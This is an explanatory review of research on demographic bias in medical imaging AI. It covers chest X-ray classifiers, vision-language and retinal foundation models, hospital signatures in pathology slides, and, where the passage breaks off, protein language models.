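In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three public collections totalling about 700,000 images: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health. They measured how often the classifiers underdiagnosed patients, meaning they labelled a patient healthy when the records showed a disease. In the Boston data, underdiagnosis was more common for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often more common still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

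A shortage of images from some groups can't explain all of these gaps. About two-thirds of the Boston images came from white patients, but 48% came from women, and the classifiers still missed disease in women more often than in men. In the NIH data, the classifiers missed disease more often in men and in patients over 80, although the test set had few images of patients that old.

The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe this as bias amplification. The labels came from clinical records, and doctors may already have missed disease in these groups, so the classifiers could be adding to an existing error. This is plausible, but the researchers found only a performance gap and didn't measure how often the records were wrong for each group. The direction of the gap also depends on the measure. Among patients classified as healthy,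 the share who were actually ill tended to be lower for women than for men.

Radiologists had generally assumed that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict self-reported race from X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied none of the training data.

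Obvious clues didn't explain how the models recognised race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of 0.55, and age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached only 0.65. The models usually did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with all of it, and were still better than chance when the researchers shrank the image to 4 × 4 pixels. A model that recognises race this easily could also use it when making a diagnosis, and many researchers suspected that this caused the differences between groups in how often models missed disease.

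### Ranking and thresholds

A classifier gives each X-ray a score for a finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Its ranking performance is how well the scores separate X-rays with the finding from X-rays without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, which is also the scale that Gichoya and colleagues used:

AUROC = P(a random X-ray with the finding scores higher than a random X-ray without it)

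To report a finding, the system also needs a decision threshold. Two rates depend on where developers set it:

- Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with the finding that score above the threshold.
- The false positive rate is the share of X-rays without the finding that score above the threshold.

Suppose a model's scores run from 0 to 100 and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. Group B's scores average five points lower than group A's, whether or not the patient has the finding, and the threshold is 50 for everyone.

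| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the finding | 40 | 35 |
| Average score with the finding | 60 | 55 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 7% |

The model ranks the X-rays equally well in both groups but misses almost twice as many cases in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 45 would give both groups the same rates, without retraining the model.

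A new threshold wouldn't be enough if the model were poor at telling group B's X-rays with the finding from those without it. If the average scores were 50 with the finding and 40 without it, the AUROC for that group would be 0.76. A threshold low enough to catch 84% of the cases would also flag half of the X-rays without the finding.

In the table, group B has more missed cases and fewer false alarms, the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. They used one threshold for everyone, so a shift in scores could explain at least part of their result.

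### CheXzero and the radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a version of OpenAI's CLIP that its developers trained further on the Boston X-rays and the accompanying radiologists' reports. CheXzero learned without diagnostic labels and works as a zero-shot classifier, comparing each X-ray with captions such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". Such a model might be expected to inherit less bias from labels, although the reports are also human judgements.

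The researchers tested CheXzero on the three American collections, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam. On 666 CheXpert images, its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three findings, and it was at least as accurate as three radiologists. However, its gaps in missed cases by sex, age and race were larger than the radiologists' average gaps.

The comparison by race probably includes very few Black patients. About 5% of CheXpert's images are of Black patients, so if the 666 images had the same mix, about 36 would be of Black patients, and fewer of those would show any particular finding.

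In PadChest, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that each appeared in more than 100 images. The share of missed cases differed by more than five percentage points between men and women for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 findings.

Some of the sex gaps are probably noise. If a finding appeared in 50 images of each sex and the model missed 30% of cases in both, chance alone would produce an average gap of about seven points. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points, was for multiple nodules, which appeared in only 102 images. The paper's margin of error for this gap is less than two points, which is far too small for so few images. The age gaps are harder to attribute to chance because so many of them are large.

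Training without labels didn't make CheXzero reliably fairer. It had smaller gaps than an ordinary classifier with similar accuracy on the Boston data, but generally larger gaps on the other four datasets.

Linear probes on CheXzero's embeddings had an AUROC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists who viewed the same 480 X-rays were fairly good at judging sex, worse at judging age, and barely better than chance at judging race. Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoded information might cause the gaps in diagnosis, although linear probes can't test whether it does.

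### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, separated ranking from thresholds on a much larger scale. They used nine public encoders, some general and some medical, without changing them. For each of 13 findings, they trained a simple classifier on each encoder's embeddings, which gave 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of cases in a validation set.

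Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, and the researchers analysed them separately. The table shows the difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. Chance would make this difference greater than zero even if a model treated all groups equally, so the table also gives the difference expected by chance.

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
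| Median difference in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false positives | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

Models that gave a group fewer false positives often missed more of its real cases. In the Boston data, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, about twice as many as chance would give. Hispanic patients were most often that group. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model wrongly reported a finding in 13% of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% from white patients, but it caught 50% of real cases in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. At Stanford, Black patients most often had the lowest rates. This pattern resembles the shift in the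 example above, although no race difference in sensitivity was statistically significant within either hospital.

The results for sex were similar. AUROC didn't differ significantly between men and women in four of the five datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues tested. In the fifth, PadChest, it differed significantly in 8 of 54 models, mostly for an enlarged heart, which the models detected better in women. False positive rates differed significantly between the sexes in 93 of 117 models tested on the Boston data but in none of the 54 tested on the NIH data.

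For age, however, 64 of the 117 models ranked X-rays significantly better for some groups than for others even within hospitals, and a new threshold can't fix that. Age also accounts for much of the apparent effect of insurance, since most differences between insurance groups were no longer significant when the researchers compared patients of similar ages. This is a reason to doubt that the earlier result for Medicaid patients was mainly due to income.

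Pooling data from different hospitals can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races. In the test data Lotfinia and colleagues used, all of the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford. When the researchers pooled the data, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race difference in AUROC, but none did within either hospital.

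Counting images instead of patients can also mislead, because several X-rays of one person tend to produce the same error. The researchers shuffled the race labels among patients so that any difference was due to chance. Tests that treated every image as independent still found a difference in false positives 52% of the time, compared with 5% for tests that kept each patient's images together. Older studies that counted images separately may therefore have reported some gaps that were due to chance.

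### Why a missing difference isn't equality

Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant race difference in AUROC, but this doesn't prove that the models rank every group equally well. In the Boston data, a difference had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before the correction for testing many models, so a real difference of 0.05 could easily go undetected.

The study also tested how well its method detects differences by adding random noise to the scores of one of the shuffled groups, which made the ranking worse for that group. When the noise produced a typical AUROC difference of 0.042, the test detected it only 25% of the time. At 0.078, it detected the difference 64% of the time. These rates are for the pooled patients, and a single hospital has fewer patients.

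Repeating the test with 117 models adds less evidence than 117 independent tests would, because the models share the same patients. To show that the groups are equal, researchers would have to choose the largest difference they consider unimportant and collect enough data to rule out anything bigger. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend this for future work.

The evidence that thresholds matter is stronger than the evidence for a difference in ranking. In Boston, the typical difference in false positives was three times what chance would produce, while the typical difference in AUROC was only 1.3 times what chance would produce. A small difference in ranking could accompany the shift in scores, but these data give little reason to think it is the main problem.

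### What pretraining contributes

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) compared a conventional network trained on CheXpert with a foundation model pretrained on ordinary photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The foundation model's features differed more by sex and race. This early comparison suggested that pretraining was a source of bias, but it couldn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data because the two models differed in many other ways.

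Lotfinia and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training 22 encoders. They trained some on all of the Boston training images and others on a subset with equal numbers of images from five racial categories. They also removed words about race, sex and age from some of the training reports and added such words to others. For comparison, they included an untrained encoder with random weights.

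| Encoder | Models with a significant race difference in false positives | Median difference per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original mix | 146 of 156 | 8.9 |
| Trained on equal numbers from each category | 75 of 78 | 9.6 |
| Trained on reports without demographic words | 25 of 26 | 9.2 |
| Random weights | 13 of 13 | 9.3 |

These differences are averages over the two hospitals. None of the 299 models built on these encoders had a significant race difference in AUROC within either hospital.

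Balancing the pretraining data did not reduce the difference in false positives, and using a random encoder with no pretraining did not remove it, which suggests that skewed pretraining data did not cause it. The random encoder is the better evidence, because the encoders trained on balanced data started from DINOv3, a general image model whose own training data could have been skewed.

The experiment can't rule out that pretraining contributes to the gap in some systems. The gaps for random and trained encoders might have different causes and be the same size by coincidence. Lotfinia and colleagues also kept every encoder fixed when they trained the classifiers, but hospitals may use models with fine-tuned encoders. Results could differ for other medical images, and separate studies have varied the pretraining population for retinal and pathology models. Still, pretraining probably doesn't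 explain most of the gap in chest X-ray classifiers of this kind.

Bias can also come from the labelled X-rays used to train the classifier on top of the encoder, because disease rates in them differ between racial groups. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, found an enlarged heart in 18.3% of CheXpert images of Black patients, compared with 11.5% for white patients. A classifier that could distinguish the groups and learned these rates would raise its predicted odds of an enlarged heart by a factor of about 1.7 for Black patients relative to white patients, producing more false positives and fewer missed cases for Black patients. Fluid around the lungs was less common in images of Black patients (33.3%) than in those of white patients (40.0%).

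This bias would be inherited from the labelled data rather than from pretraining. The labelled data probably doesn't explain everything, because Black patients at Stanford had the lowest false positive rate in 68 of the 117 models, across some findings with higher rates among Black patients and others with lower rates. Lotfinia and colleagues didn't vary the labelled data, so they couldn't measure its effect.

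Errors in the labels are another possible source of these differences. For most images in the large American collections, software extracts the labels from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that nobody had checked whether it works equally well for every group. If the labels miss a disease more often in one group, more of a model's correct detections in that group will be counted as false positives. Mottez and colleagues found that eight radiologists disagreed at similar rates on white and Asian patients (9.6% and 8.7%), and on men and women. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison had no separate figure for Black patients, and it can't reveal mistakes that all the radiologists share.

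The patients may also differ in ways that affect the image, such as other illnesses, or in how technicians take their X-rays. Very ill patients often have theirs taken in bed with a portable machine, from front to back. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients with the same age group, hospital and type of view, the race difference in false positives was still significant in 88 of the 117 models, so age and view can't fully explain it.

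### Whether models use the race and sex they encode

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, pointed out that a model might encode race without using it, and that researchers had no clear way to tell. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) argues that encoding leads to the gaps, and *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) checks whether models that encode an attribute more strongly also make less fair predictions. A more direct test of whether encoding causes the gaps is to remove the information and see whether they shrink.

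Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with the Boston data. They subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear model could predict from a patient's characteristic:

adjusted embedding = embedding − part predictable from the characteristic

With two groups, this roughly means shifting the groups' embeddings until their averages match. The researchers then trained a new diagnostic classifier on the adjusted embeddings. If the old classifier had depended on the characteristic, the new one should be less accurate. The table gives averages over six encoders.

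| Characteristic | AUROC of a probe that predicts it | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The embeddings contained more information about sex and race than about heart failure, but the classifiers relied much more on heart failure. This makes sense because heart failure often causes the findings the classifiers were meant to detect, such as fluid in the lungs. Across 24 characteristics, the strength of the link between a characteristic and a finding explained about half of the variation in how much the classifiers relied on that characteristic.

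Removing race also barely changed the race gap in AUROC, from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues likewise found that CheXzero had a race gap of 0.059 but depended very little on race. Much of the gap may be noise. Each group's average AUROC was between 0.752 and 0.767, but the gap is the best group's AUROC minus the worst group's for each finding, so chance differences alone would make it positive.

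This is good evidence that linear information about race contributes little to ranking. It is weaker evidence about error rates at a threshold, because moving all of a group's scores up or down leaves that group's AUROC unchanged. The test could therefore miss the kind of shift that Lotfinia and colleagues found.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, measured gaps between groups at a shared threshold. They mainly studied privacy, specifically whether an attacker could work out that a patient's X-ray was in the training data. They also removed linear information about sex, race and age from two encoders' embeddings of CheXpert images and trained small neural networks on the result. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the networks called ill patients healthy in one group than in a reference group, before and after removal. For age, the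 reference is the largest age group.

| Comparison | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 40 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| Patients aged 40 to 60 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Black patients, compared with white | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

Removing the encoded characteristics clearly reduced the age gaps, so encoded age probably causes part of them. The result for race is much less certain. The race gap halved with BiomedCLIP, but that change was within the margin of error, and the gap barely changed with RAD-DINO. Because Askari and Golnari removed all three characteristics at once, removing age could have caused some of the fall in the race gap if Black and white patients differed in age.

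Probes recovered sex better than any other characteristic, with an AUROC of 0.89 for BiomedCLIP and 1.00 for RAD-DINO, but the gap between men and women was close to zero before and after removal. A model can therefore encode a characteristic almost perfectly without treating the groups very differently.

Neither study removed all the demographic information. After the linear information was removed, a small neural network could still recover sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's embeddings (0.994) and race to some extent (0.666). Kim and colleagues also found that race remained easy to recover with a nonlinear probe. The networks that Askari and Golnari trained could have used the remaining information. The experiments are evidence against race as a simple, linear cause of the gaps, but they don't rule out a more complicated effect.

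### Changing the threshold or the classifier

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raised several objections to setting a separate threshold for each group, the obvious remedy when a shared threshold turns a shift in scores into different error rates. The system would need to know each patient's race, but race is partly a social category, and people may report theirs differently over time. Small groups provide too little data to set a reliable threshold, and the number of thresholds grows quickly when race, sex and age are combined. Equalising the rate of missed cases across groups can also widen the gap in false alarms.

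A hospital could instead set thresholds according to details it already records about each image. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work in which separate thresholds for front-to-back and back-to-front X-rays reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis. They didn't test any threshold method themselves, so their result shows where the gap appears, but not that a new threshold would safely remove it.

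Mottez and colleagues kept the encoder and replaced only the final classifier with a set of decision trees. This narrowed the gaps between sexes, age groups and races while maintaining or improving overall accuracy, and it worked with two encoder designs. The gaps narrowed most when they combined it with active learning, which prioritizes uncertain or under-represented cases when choosing training examples. Other developers have tried adding synthetic X-rays for groups with few real ones.

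This supports the view that developers can reduce at least some of the gaps without new pretraining. However, the researchers measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to be higher when a disease is more common. Different disease rates could therefore account for some of the original 8.7-point race gap, even if the model ranked patients equally well within each group.

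### General-purpose models

Chatbots that accept images can also read X-rays. Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and April 2026. None of the three is an approved medical device. For each of three findings, they used 1,500 CheXpert images, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers with and without the finding. The models gave a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score.

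In these results, AUROC was a poor guide to a model's final answers. For fluid in the lungs, GPT-5.4 had the best AUROC, 0.836, but answered "yes" for only 4% of the real cases. Gemini answered "yes" for 97% of them, but also for 76% of the X-rays without fluid.

Differences between men and women were mostly small, and the clearest were in false positives. Among patients without an enlarged heart, Gemini wrongly reported one in about 60% of women and 51% of men. Claude had a similar gap for fluid in the lungs, at 58% and 50%. Haupt and colleagues made many comparisons, and most of the differences were within the margin of error, so one or two gaps like these could be due to chance. Sensitivity differed little between the sexes, so these models didn't repeat the earlier pattern of missing more disease in women. The study didn't test race.

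A chatbot can also learn a patient's race or sex from the written history. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*, covering many parts of the body. Each model received eight versions of each case that differed only in the patient's stated race and sex, along with either the images or a written description of them.

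The researchers found 14 statistically significant differences in accuracy and concluded that the models were biased. But they made 288 comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 14 such differences.

Horiuchi and colleagues also suggest that asking a model to reason step by step may reduce bias, because none of the 14 differences appeared with that prompt. If the differences were noise, there was no bias for the prompt to reduce. The study can't rule out small effects. Horiuchi and colleagues also note that some changes in diagnosis could be medically reasonable, since certain diseases are more common in some groups.

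## Pretraining populations in retinal and pathology models

Auditing a finished medical model can reveal a performance gap, but not whether the pretraining data caused it. A stronger test, like varying the mix of men and women in the skin lesion data, is to pretrain two models in the same way on different populations, adapt both with the same labelled images, and compare them on the same patients:

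effect on a group = (AUROC for that group with model A) − (AUROC for that group with model B)

Suppose both models have an AUROC of 0.90 for younger patients and 0.80 for older ones. Both perform worse for older patients, but their scores are equal within each age group, so the difference between their pretraining populations didn't cause the gap. If model A instead scored 0.86 for older patients, the extra 0.06 would have to come from its pretraining data or from chance.

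### London and Shanghai

Race-balanced pretraining on chest X-rays was one test of this kind. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran another in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, using photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They took 904,170 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the same number from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. The two sets came from very different populations.

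| | London | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 68.9 | 47.3 |
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Women | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 8.7% | 1.4% |

About 46% of the London photographs came from White patients, 19% from Asian patients (few of them Chinese) and 9% from Black patients. Everyone in the Shanghai set was Chinese.

Zhou and colleagues pretrained models on each set with two methods, neither using diagnoses. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, and DINOv2 learns to give similar embeddings to different views of the same image. They then adapted each model to diagnostic tasks, either by fine-tuning the whole model or by training a linear probe.

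For each city, the models had to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels), detect diabetic macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) and predict strokes. Each task was tested with two pretraining methods and two ways of adapting the models, giving 12 comparisons per city. On Shanghai patients, the models did not differ significantly in any of the 12. On London patients, the London model did better in three, all for stroke prediction. Another 24 comparisons used six public datasets. The models did not differ significantly in 18 of these, and each did better in three of the other six.

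A model pretrained in one city therefore usually worked about as well in the other after training on some local labelled images. Zhou and colleagues suggest that stroke was the exception because it leaves only subtle traces in the shape of the blood vessels, while diabetic eye disease produces distinct lesions.

The models did differ by age. When the researchers tested linear probes for diabetic retinopathy on London patients, the Shanghai model's AUROC was 0.073 higher than the London model's for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for those over 70. Switching from London to Shanghai pretraining data therefore raised AUROC for the younger group by 0.12 relative to the older group. Each model did better than the other on the age group that was more common in its pretraining data, as we would expect if it had inherited the skew.

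Unlike the age differences, the differences by sex and ethnicity did not appear to follow the mix of the pretraining data. For macular oedema, the Shanghai model's AUROC for White patients was 0.111 higher than the London model's, although its retinal pretraining data included no White patients. In one test for diabetic retinopathy, the London model did better than the Shanghai model on Asian patients. The 0.111 difference is larger than either of the age differences above, although Zhou and colleagues describe the effects of sex and ethnicity as minimal.

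Some of these differences may not replicate. The significance tests compare five fine-tuning runs of each model on the same patients, so they don't account for how results would vary with other patients or another round of pretraining. The age result is more convincing than any single comparison because it appeared for both diseases and both pretraining methods.

The two sets differed in cameras and patient health as well as age. The London patients were sicker because they came from a hospital, while the Shanghai photographs came from community screening. To test the effect of age more directly, Zhou and colleagues replaced about a third of the London photographs with 300,000 synthetic ones that matched the ages of the younger Shanghai patients. The new model was significantly better than the original London model at detecting diabetic retinopathy in younger patients, and its overall performance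 was similar. This supports age as a cause, though the synthetic photographs may have differed from the London ones in other ways.

Age may matter more because it changes how the eye looks. The researchers found that the branching pattern of the retina's blood vessels differed between age groups even among Asian women alone, but found no significant difference between ethnic groups after similar adjustments. If this explanation is right, a group's share of the pretraining data matters most when its images look different from other groups' images.

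### Age and the number of labelled cases

The population used for fine-tuning can also affect the results. Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, fine-tuned existing pretrained models only on patients under 60 or only on patients 60 and over. They used chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart and retinal photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy. For each task, they compared the general model DINOv3 with a model pretrained on that kind of medical image.

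They kept the number of healthy examples fixed and increased the number of examples with the disease from 100 to 500 for X-rays and from 100 to 400 for retinas. They scored the models by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks real cases above healthy ones, and calculated how the advantage of younger patients' data changed:

change in advantage = (younger-only − older-only, with the most cases) − (younger-only − older-only, with the fewest cases)

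For the specialised X-ray model, training on younger patients was 0.047 worse than training on older ones with 100 cases, but about 0.015 better with 500, a shift of 0.062 towards younger patients. DINOv3 shifted towards older patients by 0.077 on the same X-rays, and both retinal models shifted towards older patients by about 0.067.

Training on a mix of ages wasn't always best. With 100 cases, the specialised X-ray model did worse when trained on the mix than on either age group alone, by 0.058 and 0.105. This is odd because the mix contains both kinds of patient. Neither difference was significant with 500 cases. The margins of error account for the choice of test patients but not for variation between training runs, so some of these differences may be noise. The results are a reason for developers to recheck the age mix whenever they add labelled data, but they don't show how to choose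 it.

### Performance gaps on tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, usually stained slices of tissue on glass slides. Many models that analyse these slides were trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection. According to *Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), more than 80% of TCGA's patients are of European ancestry.

Vaidya and colleagues (2024) trained models on TCGA and a brain tumour collection, then tested them on slides from more than 4,300 patients. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* reports that the models were more accurate for white patients than for Black patients on all three tasks. The gap was 3.7% for identifying types of breast cancer, 10.9% for types of lung cancer and 16% for predicting a mutation in brain tumours.

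Giving more weight to under-represented patients during training barely helped. Using larger foundation models as encoders narrowed the gaps but didn't close them, and the hospital group's summary doesn't include the size of the improvement. These encoders typically differ from older ones in size, training method and data, so the improvement doesn't show that a more varied pretraining population was responsible. Some patient groups were small, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

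Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for similar gaps in four pathology models across 20 types of cancer. They found significant differences by race, gender or age in 29.3% of the diagnostic tasks. Caruso, in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, describes three explanations that the team proposed:

- Some groups supplied fewer slides, although gaps sometimes appeared even when the numbers were similar.
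- Some cancers are more common in certain groups, so the models had more practice at recognising them there.
- The models may use signs of a particular mutation to identify a cancer, which works less well in groups where that mutation is rarer.

The team's remedy, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning, as CLIP does. It teaches a model to emphasise differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that it reduced the disparities by "around 88 percent". That could mean 88% of the gaps disappeared or the average gap shrank by 88%, and the consequences for patients would differ. Either way, FAIR-Path changes how a model learns to diagnose while keeping the slides it originally learned from, so much of the gap seems correctable without collecting a new pretraining set.

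### How a hospital can look like a race

Laboratories preserve tissue and mix dyes differently and use different scanners, which gives each hospital's slides a recognisable look. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures*, trained networks to identify which site had supplied a TCGA slide. The average AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer, and stayed above 0.85 after they standardised the colours. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of the image networks' performance.

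Hospitals also serve different populations, so a model that recognises the hospital can appear to recognise race. Suppose two hospitals each supply slides from 100 patients, of whom 60 are Black at the first hospital and 10 at the second. A model that identifies the hospital perfectly, and learns nothing else, will predict whether a patient is Black with an AUROC of 0.77. It would do no better than chance on patients from a third hospital.

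Howard and colleagues checked for this by putting all of each hospital's slides into either the training set or the test set. In the usual method, slides from one hospital can appear in both. The table shows the AUROC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry.

| Cancer | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Lung (squamous cell) | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |

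For breast and lung cancer, the models' apparent ability to recognise ancestry disappeared. The University of Chicago was the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry, and models trained with hospitals mixed together misclassified its patients of European ancestry as African more often. The Chicago test illustrates the problem, but it had only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry, which is too few to measure the effect reliably.

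The same confusion can affect diagnosis, as happened when Lotfinia and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from two hospitals. If a model's performance gap between racial groups comes from misreading one hospital's slides, adding slides from Black patients at other hospitals might help little, because the model has to handle that hospital's staining.

In Howard and colleagues' tests, models predicted the grade of kidney tumours and the hormone receptor status of breast tumours almost as well when no hospital's slides appeared in both the training and test data. These features visibly change the tissue, so the models could learn from those changes instead of from differences between hospitals.

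### Hospital signatures in pretrained encoders

The look of a hospital's slides is easy to detect, even with a network never trained on tissue. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) used two networks with the same design to identify which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a slide. Features from a network trained on ordinary pictures gave 70% accuracy, while features from one trained to classify cancers in TCGA gave more than 86%. Training on TCGA slides probably strengthened the institutional signature, although the network was not trained to identify institutions.

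de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology encoders on 2,000 small images, covering five types of cancer from five centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the closest embeddings and calculated:

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

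An index below 1 means that an image's neighbours share its centre more often than its cancer type. Virchow2, at 1.2, was the only encoder to score above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the 0.84 of the older model it was meant to improve on. A simple classifier could identify the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy.

This also affected the diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each image the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, then looked at the neighbours responsible for each wrong answer. If the centre didn't matter, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the image. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the same centre.

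The problem persists in larger and newer encoders. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 encoders and found none fully robust to differences between centres. Encoders trained on more data tended to do better (a correlation of 0.69). Standardising the stain colours and also correcting the embeddings didn't eliminate the drop in accuracy from one centre to another.

### Demographic information within one health system

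Hospital signatures don't fully explain why pathology models can predict patients' demographics. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai in New York, which stains and scans its slides centrally. Using embeddings from a pathology encoder, they predicted sex with an average AUROC of 0.828, age group with 0.733 and self-reported race with 0.662. For race, the results ranged from close to chance in the pancreas (0.526) to 0.793 in skin.

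Training on equal numbers from each group lowered the average for race only to 0.644. Comparing patients with similar diagnoses also had little effect. In skin, pigment is a plausible clue, but doctors may also take biopsies for different reasons in different groups, and central staining doesn't remove that difference.

The breast results appear to conflict with Howard and colleagues' finding that models could not predict ancestry once the hospitals were separated. Chen and colleagues predicted race from breast tissue with an AUROC of 0.750, and 0.743 among patients with similar diagnoses. They had about 29,000 breast cases with a recorded race, compared with Howard's 905 patients, and their slides included healthy and benign tissue. They also predicted self-reported race rather than genetic ancestry. Breast tissue may therefore contain faint signs of race that a model can learn from enough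 slides, while a model trained on fewer slides from many hospitals may learn differences in staining instead.

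## Protein language models and over-represented species

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. Protein language models are trained on millions of these strings, without labels describing what the proteins do. Some species account for far more of the strings than others, so a model could inherit a bias toward their proteins, much as CLIP inherited gender bias from web captions.

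### How a model scores a protein

The widely used ESM2 models learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein sequence from the rest of the sequence. ProGen2 models learn to predict each amino acid from the ones before it. Both kinds of training reward a model for giving a high probability to the actual amino acid.

A sequence's likelihood combines these probabilities. For ProGen2 it is their product. ESM2 doesn't produce a likelihood directly, so researchers hide each amino acid in turn and average the results:

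log-likelihood = (1/*L*) × sum over positions *i* of log P(*x*ᵢ, given the rest of the sequence)

Here *L* is the length of the protein and *x*ᵢ is the amino acid at position *i*. If the model typically gives the correct amino acid a probability of 30%, the score is log 0.3, or about −1.2.

Protein designers usually want to improve a protein's fitness, meaning how well it does something useful, such as binding to a target or staying folded when hot. Laboratory tests are slow, so designers often use likelihood as a stand-in. They score a mutation by comparing two probabilities at the position that changes:

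score = log P(new amino acid) − log P(original amino acid)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 60% and the replacement 6%, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, which suggests that the mutation is harmful.

This works because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations. If an amino acid rarely appears at some position in natural proteins, it probably works badly there. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* notes that variants with higher likelihoods tend to have higher measured fitness. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025), in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, cite an experiment in which researchers used a group of language models to make antibodies bind more tightly, without giving the models any information about the antibodies' target. But an amino acid can also be rare at a position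 in the training data because biologists have sequenced few of the species that have it there.

### How the databases became uneven

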